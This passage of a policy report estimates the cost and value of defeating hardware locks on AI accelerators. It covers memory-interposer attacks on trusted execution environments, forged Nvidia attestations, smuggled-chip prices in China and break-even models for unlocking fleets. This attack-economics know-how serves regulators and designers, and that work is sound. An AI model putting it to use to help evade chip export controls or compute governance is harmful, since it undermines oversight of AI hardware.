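| DDRop | September 2026 | Under $200 | DDR5 | Intel and AMD servers, with more limited effects on AMD |

The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, which developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. The Hacker News (2025) gives WireTap's price, including the logic analyser. Intel (2025) lists the Xeon generations exposed to the first three attacks. DDRop's price comes from SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

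The attacks are also quick. WireTap's developers extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that TEE.fail takes three minutes and that one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which the holder of a governed chip would normally have.

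WireTap and TEE.fail exploit deterministic encryption, which makes the same data stored at the same address always look the same. An attacker who can't read the data can still recognise repeats and work backwards from them. Intel's early version for personal computers used stronger encryption but protected no more than 256 megabytes, according to Goodin. Server chips may have to protect terabytes, and the stronger method slows them down too much at that scale. The chipmakers accepted weaker protection to make the product practical, and the makers of governed accelerators would face similar pressure.

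None of these prices includes labour. If the six people listed as authors on TEE.fail's poster had each spent half a year on the project, at €5,000 a week, the labour would have cost €780,000. But the next attacker doesn't have to pay that. Battering RAM and DDRop both published what others need to build their devices, so most of the fixed cost of those attacks is already paid.

A rate of decline calculated from these two figures would mostly reflect error in the earlier estimate. A fall from $170,000 to $1,000 in five years is a factor of 170, which would mean the cost halved about every eight months. Chuang and colleagues don't claim that prices fell that fast, and they call the earlier figures "vastly overestimated". Much of the difference may be a mistake in the original estimate, and a hobbyist might have managed a comparable attack on older memory years earlier.

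The more recent fall looks more like real progress. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The new board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. It also uses a different method, making the memory discard new data so that the processor keeps using old data. A covert attacker would gain more from the smaller size and normal speed than from saving $800.

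Two other attacks from 2026 need no special equipment, so tracking the price of interposers would not have predicted them. ETH Zurich's Fabricked forges AMD attestations by interfering with the processor's startup, and it succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD has released firmware updates against it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

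### Borrowed reports from Nvidia chips

TEE.fail also defeated the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips without breaking into the chips themselves. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that each chip has a private signing key, fused in during manufacture and never exposed to software. Nvidia's service checks a report from the chip and measurements from the Intel or AMD processor beside it before releasing any secrets to a protected workload.

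Chuang and colleagues had extracted the Intel key, so they could forge the processor's half. For the other half, they used a genuine report from an Nvidia chip in a different computer. According to Goodin, this worked because Nvidia's reports were not tied to the virtual machine that the chip was serving. Goodin lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as chips with the feature. The researchers then ran workloads with no protection while passing the check, and did not need to own an accelerator.

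Like the attacks on certified security chips, this one threatens mechanisms that report on a chip's use more than those that restrict it. If a governed chip relied on the host processor to prove what it was running, an attacker could falsify the proof with $1,000 of equipment, even if attacking the accelerator itself would cost $50 million. The attacker can also use one extracted key to sign false reports for other machines, so the cost per chip is close to zero until someone notices and stops trusting that key.

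### Outside the threat model

Intel, AMD and Nvidia all exclude physical attacks from what they promise to protect against. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing a 2021 paper that stated this limit, and said it would not add an entry to the public list of vulnerabilities. But it recommended an integrity-checking mode on its newer Xeons as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk.

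This is a reasonable position for a cloud company that guards its own data centres. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also says that machines in tightly guarded buildings are harder to attack, because someone has to get inside to install the interposer. But guards don't protect a governed chip in this way, because they work for the attacker.

The chipmakers' marketing has been less clear than their technical papers. Goodin quotes Nvidia as claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". An estimator should rely on the threat model in the technical documents. If it excludes physical attacks, the estimator should not count the feature as raising the cost of those attacks.

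Chips already sold will stay vulnerable to the interposers. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change how its current processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* also concludes that a fix requires new hardware. Some users have instead begun accepting attestations only from processors known to be in secure locations. That would help a regulator only if it trusted whoever runs the location or could station inspectors there.

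The mistaken price had consequences for blockchain projects, some of which had argued that physical attacks on these processors required a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment. Chuang and colleagues cite a paper by one of them, Secret Network, which had a market value of $57 million, and showed they could obtain the master key shared by all its validators. In *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, published a year before TEE.fail, Bellemare (2024) had urged researchers to establish the precise costs of such attacks so that designers could account for them.

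### Whether AI lowers the cost of labour

Expert labour makes up most of the cost of the first break on path B, so a tool that saved experts' time could reduce that cost far more than a cheaper laser would. AI systems are the obvious candidate, but the evidence that they help with hardware attacks is much weaker than the evidence that they help with software hacking.

Machine learning has defeated some hardware protections. A physical unclonable function is a circuit that derives a chip's fingerprint from tiny variations in manufacturing. One type accepts a very large number of challenges and gives a response to each, and Bellemare notes that machine-learning attacks have been especially effective against it. The type commonly used to generate keys has too few challenges for these attacks to work. The successful attacks used software trained for one task, so we can't tell from them how much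 time a general AI system would save a team looking for a new attack.

Extrapolating from software hacking is most convincing where the weakness is in software. Fabricked exploited mistakes in the order and priority of start-up operations, and an AI system could plausibly find such mistakes by reading code and documentation. It could also help with the reverse engineering behind an attack like EUCLEAK. It can't do much about the time needed to prepare a sample, wait for a machine or repeat a fault a million times, though it might choose better settings and so need fewer attempts.

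If AI halved the expert labour needed to find each attack, the cost of the first break on path B would fall from about €700,000 to €355,000. On path C it would fall only from about €1 million to €735,000, because the machines would cost as much as before. Repeating the edit on 100,000 accelerators would still cost about €2.5 billion with rented machines. AI would therefore make little difference to the cost of unlocking a large fleet unless it found a different attack that was easier to repeat.

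The red-team programme described earlier could directly measure how much AI tools speed up an attack. Two teams of similar skill would attack the same chip, one with AI tools and one without, and record their hours. One pair of teams would be a small sample, but it would be better evidence than a score on a software-hacking test.

Defenders can use AI too. Harrison and colleagues review work on computer vision for inspecting circuit boards, including systems that classify components and read their markings. These systems could help an inspector find an added interposer, but not a flaw in the chip's design.

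### Circuits that are harder to edit

Some attacks are becoming harder. The most common focused ion beams, which use gallium, are already too coarse for chips made with processes below 7 nanometres, according to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Attacking those chips takes a newer machine, which is hard to buy second-hand. Some newer manufacturing processes also move the power wiring to the back of the silicon, which puts metal in the way of attacks from that side.

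Finding the right circuit is harder too. A circuit board has tens to thousands of components, as Harrison and colleagues point out, whereas a chip may have more than a billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, or about 20 billion gates at four transistors each. At the 30 cents a gate that Anderson reported for reverse engineering, reconstructing all of it would cost

20 × 10⁹ gates × $0.30 = $6 billion

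compared with $30,000 for a smartcard. This overstates the problem, because much of a processor consists of repeated structures that an attacker could skip. A single licence-checking block of 40,000 transistors would cost only $3,000 at the same rate, once someone had found it. It also ignores the extra difficulty of imaging finer circuits, so the true price per gate could be much higher.

Accelerators also keep their fastest memory in stacks inside the package, with no slot for an interposer. The memory attacks are therefore a poor guide to the cost of tampering with that memory, though they are still useful for estimating the cost of attacking the ordinary server processor next to the accelerator. James Petrie suggests hiding some of the security blocks in the logic layers of the memory stacks, where they would be harder to reach.

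These changes raise the initial cost of attacking each new generation of chips, but the cost still falls for chips already in use because their circuits stay the same while tools improve.

### A formula for the falling cost

If the cost of an attack halves at regular intervals, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ · 2^(−t/h)

where C₀ is the cost when the designers freeze the design and h is the number of years it takes to halve. Suppose a chip costs $50 million to break at design freeze and h is three years. After five years the cost is

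$50 million × 2^(−5/3) ≈ $16 million

and after eight years it is about $8 million. That could take the attack from five times RAND's $10 million budget for a standard state operation to slightly below it.

The three-year figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Halving time | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.6 million | $0.2 million |
| 3 years | $16 million | $8 million |
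| 6 years | $28 million | $20 million |
| 10 years | $35 million | $29 million |

To estimate h properly, someone would have to price the same attack goal on the same chip at different dates. If one red team needed $4 million to unlock an accelerator and another needed $2.5 million three years later, the halving time would be

h = 3 / log₂(4/2.5) ≈ 4.4 years

The second team should be about as skilled as the first and must not have seen its method, or the comparison would measure the value of the instructions. Two teams' results can still differ a lot by luck, so a regulator would want several pairs of teams. Price lists for the same machine over ten years would help to separate the effect of cheaper equipment from that of cheaper labour.

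A single h also applies one rate to costs that change at different rates. Equipment may halve in price every few years, but wages don't, and the published rent for focused ion beams has hardly changed. It would be more accurate to give labour, equipment and machine time separate rates and add up the results. For an attack that is mostly skilled manual work, an h of three years is probably too short unless AI takes over some of the work.

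Smooth decline is the other doubtful part of the formula. The memory attacks show that the public price can drop suddenly when someone publishes a method. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a cheap attack on a given chip becomes public. The chance of getting through eight years without one is

0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

In the remaining third of cases, the $8 million figure would be far too high. An estimate should therefore include both a gradual decline and a separate chance of a sudden drop. The 5% is also a guess, but the record of broken certified products gives some basis for it. There is no comparable evidence for h.

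### How often to review a certificate

Certification schemes deal with ageing evidence by limiting how long it counts. The limit is five years for a FIPS 140-3 module, but the German and Dutch bodies allow only 18 months for the oldest certificate in a composite chain. If the cost of an attack halves every three years, it falls by 29% in 18 months and 69% in five years. If it halved every year, it would fall by 97% in five years.

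The shorter period suits accelerators better, since five years is most or all of their useful life. It would also be affordable. ENISA's guideline of three person-months of testing costs about €65,000, so three reviews over five years would cost less than €200,000 for a fleet worth €3 billion. A laboratory would need more time for a design as large as an accelerator, but even ten times that amount would be less than 0.1% of the fleet's value.

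The scope of the review matters as much as the interval. If the original evaluation excluded physical attacks, as chipmakers do for their trusted execution environments, a laboratory could repeat it every 18 months without having to consider a $50 interposer. Reviewers would need permission to add attacks that the first evaluation left out.

A review also cannot strengthen chips that the holder already has, unless a firmware update can fix the flaw and the holder installs it. A regulator could still refuse further exports of the same model, issue shorter licences or inspect more often. These measures work best against a holder who still needs something from the regulator, and would do little about a state that already had its 100,000 accelerators and no longer cared about detection.

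## Valuing the compute that a break would unlock

A state that already has 100,000 locked accelerators will pay to unlock them only if it can't get the same computing power more cheaply elsewhere. Suppose it plans work worth €200,000 per chip but could buy unrestricted chips for €40,000 each. Unlocking a chip then saves it €40,000, not €200,000. The value of a break, per chip, is

V = min(W, A₁, A₂, …, Aₖ)

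where W is what the computing power is worth to the attacker and each A is the full cost of getting the same amount another way. An alternative counts only if the attacker can get enough of it in time. The list price matters only to buyers who can order from the maker.

The best evidence on these costs comes from China, where US export controls keep buyers from ordering Nvidia's best chips. These buyers can buy smuggled chips, rent chips in other countries, import the chips that the US government licenses, or use Chinese chips.

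### Smuggled chips

The most widely reported price is for a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. The figures up to April 2026 come from *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters story in The Standard. Those for June come from the Financial Times, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The later figures come from *倒卖B300* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, and from the South China Morning Post, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026).

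| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 5.5 to 7 million yuan | Caijing, The Standard |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | Over 15 million yuan | Caijing |
| 10 October 2026 | Over 17 million yuan | Caijing |
| Around 1 December 2026 | About 22 million yuan ($3 million) | Freedom Bunker |

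The latest price works out at $375,000 a chip. The size of the premium depends on which US price is used. The South China Morning Post found US listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million a server, which makes the Chinese price 2.5 to 4 times as high. The Washington Post used a US price of $500,000 to $600,000 and put the Chinese price at five to six times that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

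These are mostly asking prices, and some of the sellers have nothing to sell. Caijing followed a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August to find B300s. He went to a hotel where an owner of some servers was supposedly staying and found 40 or 50 people waiting, all of them middlemen like him. Two months later he still hadn't closed a deal. Hindustan Times also warns, in *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*, that many online sellers may be middlemen or scammers.

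A bank loan is better evidence because the lender had its own money at risk. According to Freedom Bunker, Bloomberg traced a rack of 72 closely related chips to a Shanghai data centre whose owner had pledged the rack as collateral for a $14 million loan, or about $194,000 a chip. Lenders usually lend less than the collateral is worth, so the loan supports a value well above the US price, though not necessarily $375,000.

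Quantity matters as much as price to someone replacing a large fleet. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 at 8-bit precision. The estimate averages the results of two methods. One scales up known cases of diverted chips, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling becomes known. The other multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by what each seems to sell.

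Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024, and Epoch quotes the median as 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. As a rough check, CNAS counted 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

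Court cases account for part of the total. In the largest, US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch estimates that the $2.5 billion represents about 80,000 chips, or $31,000 each, close to the €30,000 assumed for the running example. A plea deal in a much smaller case covers 1,776 H100s. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee in 2025 cited eight networks that had each shown journalists evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

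Smuggling can be cheap. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says a shell company typically costs a few thousand dollars to set up. In one case, a smuggler used one in Malaysia to order 2,400 chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and shipped them to China. Most of the premium therefore probably reflects scarcity and the risk of arrest.

The holder in the running example could try to buy 100,000 smuggled replacements instead of breaking the locks. Epoch's central estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, so the order would be over a third of a year's supply and would push the price up. If makers put locks in every new accelerator, newly smuggled chips would be locked too. Only older models would remain unlocked, and a break would become more valuable as they wore out.

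### Rented, licensed and domestic chips

Until late 2026, renting chips abroad was an easy way around the controls. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes a typical arrangement. The Indonesian company Indosat bought the servers, installed them in Jakarta and rented them to a Chinese firm, apparently legally.

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close this route. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), companies already providing such access above a set threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the threshold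 at the computing power of about 750 H100s. The Jakarta cluster, at nearly 6,000 H100-equivalents, would be well over the threshold, but a small research group could still rent what it needs.

The rule raised B300 prices in China, where the chips became scarcer, and lowered them elsewhere. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. The US rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19, according to Freedom Bunker, and some multi-year rates elsewhere reportedly fell by 30% to 40%. The same break could therefore be worth much more to an attacker in Shenzhen than to one in Singapore.

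The $3 million price of a server in China would cover about six years of continuous US rental at $7.19 an hour. That is probably longer than the chips will be useful, so a buyer who could rent freely would not pay that price.

Licensed exports should have been cheaper still. The US government agreed to let Chinese companies buy the H200, an improved H100, subject to a volume cap and a 25% charge. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that the cap would allow 900,000 H200s. The Insider's *WP*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the Commerce Department approved sales of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips early in 2026. But Chinese customs had orders to block the H200, and by June Nvidia had sold none to Chinese companies, so licensed exports were not yet an actual alternative.

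That leaves domestic chips. Huawei launched its Ascend 950PR in March 2026, but output is limited and its software is far behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and will accept higher costs when they can't get them.

To price that penalty, an estimator needs to know how much useful work a domestic chip does. Suppose it costs €20,000 and does 40% of the work of the running example's accelerator, including time lost to software faults. Replacing one accelerator then takes 2.5 chips, or €50,000. If each draws 1.2 kilowatts and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra 1.5 chips add about €1,600 a year, which brings the five-year total to roughly €58,000. Inefficient chips are therefore a modest extra expense unless the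 holder is short of electricity.

The table applies each alternative to one accelerator in the running example, assuming it performs like an H100. Epoch's case figures imply that a B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s. The rental estimate uses the same ratio for a B300, which gives $2.88 an hour, and assumes that rents fall by 30% a year.

| Cheapest alternative available in quantity | Value of unlocking one accelerator for five years |
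|---|---|
| Licensed purchase, with the 25% charge | €37,500 |
| Domestic chips | About €58,000 |
| Renting abroad | About €70,000 |
| Smuggled chips, at 2.5 to 6 times the list price | €75,000 to €180,000 |

The rental figure is somewhat too high, because rent also pays for the building, power and staff, which the holder of an unlocked chip has to provide. The figure for smuggled chips is the least certain, because it applies a premium measured on B300s to a less powerful chip.

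### How the value falls with age

An ageing chip loses value because buyers pay less for computing power on an old chip than on a new one, and because computing power in general gets cheaper.

Chinese resale prices give a rough measure of how much less buyers pay for computing power on older chips. By Epoch's figures, an A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, has about 0.32 times the computing power of an H100. Late in 2025, an eight-chip A100 server cost about 200,000 yuan, or 79,000 yuan per H100-equivalent, while a B300 server cost about 200,000 yuan per H100-equivalent. Computing power on the A100 therefore cost about 40% as much as on the B300, a discount of about 17% a year, compounded over the five years between the chips.

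Rents give a measure of the second. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* reported in 2024 that eight A100s cost about $10 an hour in the US, or roughly $4 per H100-equivalent. The B300's rent in late 2026 works out at $2.88, a fall of about 15% a year. Combining the two rates gives

1 − (0.83 × 0.85) ≈ 29%

a year, close to the 30% assumed above. The match could be luck, since one rate comes from Chinese resale prices and the other from US rents.

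If the value of a chip-year falls by 30% a year, most of a chip's value comes early. A holder that needs two years to free the fleet still has 60% of the chip-years but only 39% of the value. Based on the rental figures, a chip worth €70,000 at the start is worth about €27,000 after those two years.

A shortage can reverse the decline, though. By June 2026, the A100 server's price had tripled to as much as 600,000 yuan, according to the Financial Times. Its computing power then sold for about 60% of the B300's price, up from 40%, although the chip was by then half a year older. Locked chips in a state under an embargo might therefore hold their value for longer than they would in a normal market.

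A policy change can suddenly reduce the value of breaking a chip's lock. Freedom Bunker reports that President Trump suggested allowing Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B300, into China within two to three years. If a buyer expected this, breaking the lock on a Blackwell chip would be worth at most the price of two or three years' access.

### Buying locked chips and already holding them

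A smuggler who wants to sell unlocked chips has to buy the locked ones first. The gain per chip is

G = V − P − s

where P is the price of a locked chip and s is the cost of getting it to the customer. A state that received its chips under an agreement has already spent P and can't recover it by leaving the lock alone. Its gain is

G = V − U

where U is the value of whatever the chip can still do while locked. If the state has withdrawn from the agreement and its licences have run out, U is close to zero, and almost the whole value of the computing power is its gain.

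Late in 2025, a server with eight B300 chips sold for about $500,000 in the US and 4 million yuan, or roughly $570,000, in China. If the chips had carried a lock that stopped them from working in China, and had still sold at the ordinary US price, unlocking them would have earned a smuggler about $9,000 a chip before the cost of smuggling. A state that already held the locked chips would have gained about $71,000 a chip.

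A year later, at prices of $375,000 a chip in China and $96,000 to $150,000 in the US, the smuggler's margin would have been $225,000 to $279,000, and the state's gain would have risen to $375,000. The smuggler's incentive grew at least 25-fold in that year, while the state's grew about fivefold. Estimates of whether smugglers would attack a lock therefore go out of date much faster than estimates of whether a state would.

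Smugglers can also drive down their own prices by supplying too many chips. In 2024, when smuggled chips were plentiful, eight A100s rented for $6 an hour in China, less than in the US. A class break could release enough chips to bring that discount back and eliminate the profit that made the attack worthwhile. This wouldn't deter a state that wants to use the chips rather than sell them.

An unlocked chip would probably be worth slightly less to either attacker than an ordinary one. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and the maker of a governed chip would presumably refuse to repair unlocked ones. The user might also worry about a second, hidden control. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Nvidia denied the allegation. A state that suspects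 backdoors in an ordinary export chip would have more reason to distrust a chip that it knows contains a lock.

### Whether a state would pay far above the market

No market price reflects what computing power for codebreaking or weapons design is worth to a state. This strategic value raises W, but W affects the value of a break only if every alternative costs more than W. If smuggled chips are a third of China's AI computing power, as Epoch estimates, the country has about 2 million H100-equivalents in total. A weapons laboratory that urgently needed 5,000 could take them from a domestic company and pay compensation. The country would lose the work the company could no longer do, and the market price reflects the value of that work reasonably well. As long as a state has plenty of unrestricted chips at home, one urgent project doesn't make a locked chip worth much more than the price of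 an unlocked one.

There is little public evidence of states paying extreme prices. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists tenders for restricted chips from Chinese public bodies, but the quantities are small. Shanghai Maritime University, for example, wanted two A800 data-centre chips and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. Public tenders wouldn't include secret military purchases, so the army could be paying much more. The $3 million quotes don't show whether it is, because most of the reported demand comes from technology companies.

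China's treatment of the H200 is stronger evidence that there are limits to what a state will give up for more compute. Its customs service blocked chips that Washington had approved, while Chinese companies were paying several times the US price for smuggled ones. The government evidently thought that protecting Huawei and avoiding dependence on American suppliers mattered more than having the chips immediately. It may still value compute highly but expect a domestic industry to provide more of it in the long run, and it might choose differently in a crisis.

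The argument for a very high strategic value is most convincing when the state has no alternatives. Suppose a treaty has put locks in every advanced chip in the country, and the state then withdraws and faces an embargo. It has no unrestricted chips to requisition, so W sets the value of a break. An estimator then has no price to work from, but can look at what the state would spend on the whole project. If a weapons programme is worth €5 billion to the state and needs 5,000 chips, unlocking them can't be worth more than €1 million per chip.

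That figure would not apply to the whole fleet. If the state used the other 95,000 accelerators for ordinary commercial work worth €70,000 each, the total value would be

(5,000 × €1 million) + (95,000 × €70,000) ≈ €11.7 billion

so 5% of the chips would account for 43% of the value. Multiplying €1 million by all 100,000 would instead give €100 billion, more than eight times too much.

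## Comparing cost with value: a worked estimate

Petrie and Aarne would call flexHEG secure enough if getting round it cost more than it gained for most actors in most circumstances. To apply that test to a particular chip, an estimator has to put the cost of the attack and the value of the unlocked chips into one calculation. An attack on N chips pays when

N·(y·w − a − m) > F

where w is the value of an unrestricted chip to the attacker, a is the price of a locked chip, y is the yield, m is the cost of attacking one chip, and F is the fixed cost of finding the attack. The break-even number of chips is

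N* = F / (y·w − a − m)

If the expression in brackets is zero or negative, the attacker loses money on every chip and no fleet is large enough.

N is the number of chips attacked, including those that don't survive. The cost m excludes the price of ruined chips, because y already accounts for them. The earlier formula for destructive tamper responses included that price in the marginal cost, so using its result here would count ruined chips twice. A smuggler has to pay a price a for each chip, but a is zero for a state that already holds its chips and can't use them without a licence.

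### Break-even numbers for the three paths

All the inputs below are illustrative. The estimate starts with w at $45,000 and a at $30,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also uses $30,000 for an H100, which is a 2023 price. The fixed cost for paths A and B ranges from $2 million to $50 million. The low end is somewhat above the earlier reconstructions, and the high end allows for the possibility that an accelerator is much harder to break than a small security chip. The fixed cost for path C is $200 million because the circuits involved are so fine.

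| | m | y | F | Break-even for a smuggler (a = $30,000) | Break-even for a holder (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A (shared secret) | $0 | 100% | $2 million | 133 | 44 |
| | | | $50 million | 3,333 | 1,111 |
| Path B (repeated fault) | $500 | 98% | $2 million | 147 | 46 |
| | | | $50 million | 3,676 | 1,147 |
| Path C (circuit edit) | $20,000 | 80% | $200 million | Never | 12,500 |

On path C the smuggler loses $14,000 on every chip. If an unrestricted chip were worth $90,000, path C would become profitable at 9,091 chips. The holder in the running example doesn't have to buy the chips, so the same attack becomes profitable at 12,500 chips even if an unrestricted chip is worth $45,000.

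For a fleet of 100,000 chips, the fixed cost hardly matters. On path B, an F of $50 million comes to $500 a chip, while the holder gains $43,600 a chip before that cost. To make path B unprofitable, the designers would have to raise F to $4.36 billion, raise m to $43,600, or cut the yield to about 2%.

The $20,000 for each edit on path C is 40 hours of machine time at $500 an hour, and it may be too low. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for hardware that makes AI models harder to copy, says renting a laboratory for invasive attacks costs $5,000 to $10,000 a day. At that rate, 40 hours spread over five days would cost $25,000 to $50,000. The paper's figures are rough, since it also says reverse engineering takes three to six months but gives a minimum cost of $50,000, which would pay for at most ten days in the laboratory.

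### Recomputing with the prices of 2026

A w of $45,000 is near the bottom of the earlier range of $37,500 to $180,000 for the running example's accelerator. The price of Nvidia's newer B300 in China has moved much further than that.

The April price in the table comes from The Standard, and Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reported the same rise. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives the June price. A trader quoted in The Insider's *В Китае открыто продают запрещенные к экспорту в Китай чипы Nvidia* recalled in late November that a server had cost $2 million two months before. Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) puts the early November price at $2.8 million. The last row uses the lowest quote in Tom's Hardware, $3 million. The smuggler pays $62,500 a chip in late 2025 and $69,000 after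 that. F is $50 million for path B and $200 million for path C, and the other inputs stay the same.

| Date | w, per chip | Path B, smuggler | Path C, smuggler | Path C, holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $71,000 | 7,600 | Never | 5,430 |
| April 2026 | $125,000 | 940 | 18,200 | 2,500 |
| June 2026 | $137,500 | 770 | 9,500 | 2,220 |
| Late September 2026 | $250,000 | 280 | 1,800 | 1,110 |
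| Early November 2026 | $350,000 | 180 | 1,050 | 770 |
| Late November 2026 | $375,000 | 170 | 950 | 710 |

Editing circuits went from a certain loss for a smuggler to a method that could turn a profit with fewer than a thousand chips in about a year, although neither the chip nor the attack had changed. The US price also matters when the margin is thin. Thubron puts it at about $400,000 a server, or $50,000 a chip, and at that price a smuggler using path C in June would break even at 5,000 chips instead of 9,500.

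Rents help show whether buyers were paying for use or only speculating. In April, a B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, according to The Standard, or about $41,000 per chip per year. If the rent fell by 30% a year, five years' rent would total about $113,000, not far below the purchase price of $125,000. The April purchase price therefore looks like a fair measure of what the chip could earn, though rent also covers power and a building.

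The $375,000 figure is harder to trust because it is an asking price, and the trader who remembered $2 million servers also said that demand becomes very low above a certain price. Someone selling 100,000 unlocked chips would run into that limit. A safer figure is the $194,000 a chip that one lender advanced against smuggled hardware. At that value, a smuggler on path C would break even at about 3,000 chips.

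The price could still rise or fall. Hindustan Times reports that one trader told the New York Post that supplies might run out within two or three months. But Semafor reports that some of China's biggest technology companies were scrambling for Huawei chips after a new AI model suggested the chips could perform very well, and a good domestic substitute would lower w.

An attacker also has to pay F before earning anything. The same trader claimed that people in the business made around $15 million a month. If so, they could pay for the $50 million search on path B in under four months, but they would need more than a year to pay the $200 million for path C.

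### How long the work takes

The break-even formula assumes the whole fleet is unlocked on one day. On path B, 20 stations that each process 10 chips a day would take 500 days to process 100,000 chips. On path C, 50 machines that each process one chip a week would take 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years.

Delay costs the holder money because the chips are losing value. Suppose the search takes two years, a chip is worth $45,000 at delivery, and the value of a year's use falls by 30% a year over a five-year life. If the holder then spends 500 days on path B with 20 stations, the average chip has 26% of its original value left when it is unlocked. With 200 stations, the work takes 50 days and the average chip has 37% left, a difference of about $480 million across the fleet. At the earlier price of €11,000 for a test bench, the extra 180 stations would cost about $2 million. A sensible attacker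 would therefore use more than 20 stations, so the estimator should ask how many the attacker could get.

Adding machines would not make path C profitable. In the three years left after the search, 50 machines could treat about 7,800 chips, well short of the 12,500 needed to break even. Even if the holder had enough machines to edit the whole fleet overnight, each chip would by then have only about $17,400 of value left. At a yield of 80%, the expected value is $13,900 per chip, less than the $20,000 the edit costs, so path C loses money at any number of chips. If about 640 machines spread the work over the last three years, a chip would have to be worth about $172,000 at delivery for the attack to break even.

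This supports Ansari's view that editing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state, as long as the state wants the chips for ordinary work. That view doesn't hold for the weapons programme in the earlier example, where the state needed 5,000 chips and valued them at €1 million each, or €5 billion in total. At a yield of 80%, the state would attack 6,250 chips, which would cost $125 million, or $325 million with the search. The 50 machines would finish in about two and a half years.

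A smuggler loses less to a slow search, because they can wait until it succeeds before buying any chips. But a newer model may have replaced the chip by then.

The attack may also get cheaper over time. Suppose F and m on path C both halve every three years, which is fast given how little published rents for focused ion beams have changed. After three years, F is $100 million and m is $10,000. A holder who receives the same chip model then, with each chip still worth $45,000 when unlocked, breaks even at 3,846 chips instead of 12,500. Waiting doesn't help a holder whose chips have already arrived, because in two years the attack gets 37% cheaper but the chips lose 61% of their value. Falling costs are therefore mainly a problem for a maker who keeps selling the same lock for years.

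### Which input moves the answer most

The table varies one input at a time on path C, for a holder with 100,000 chips. It values each chip as of the day it is unlocked and starts from a net gain of $1.4 billion.

| Input | Range | Net gain at the low end | Net gain at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | $50 million to $1 billion | $1.55 billion | $0.6 billion |
| m | $6,500 to $50,000 | $2.75 billion | Loss of $1.6 billion |
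| y | 50% to 95% | $0.05 billion | $2.08 billion |
| w | $37,500 to $180,000 | $0.8 billion | $12.2 billion |

The value of a chip affects the size of the gain most, but only m turns the gain into a loss. The low end of m assumes that the holder buys the machines and runs them day and night, and the high end uses the most expensive daily rent. A red team could narrow that range considerably by editing twenty chips and recording the hours.

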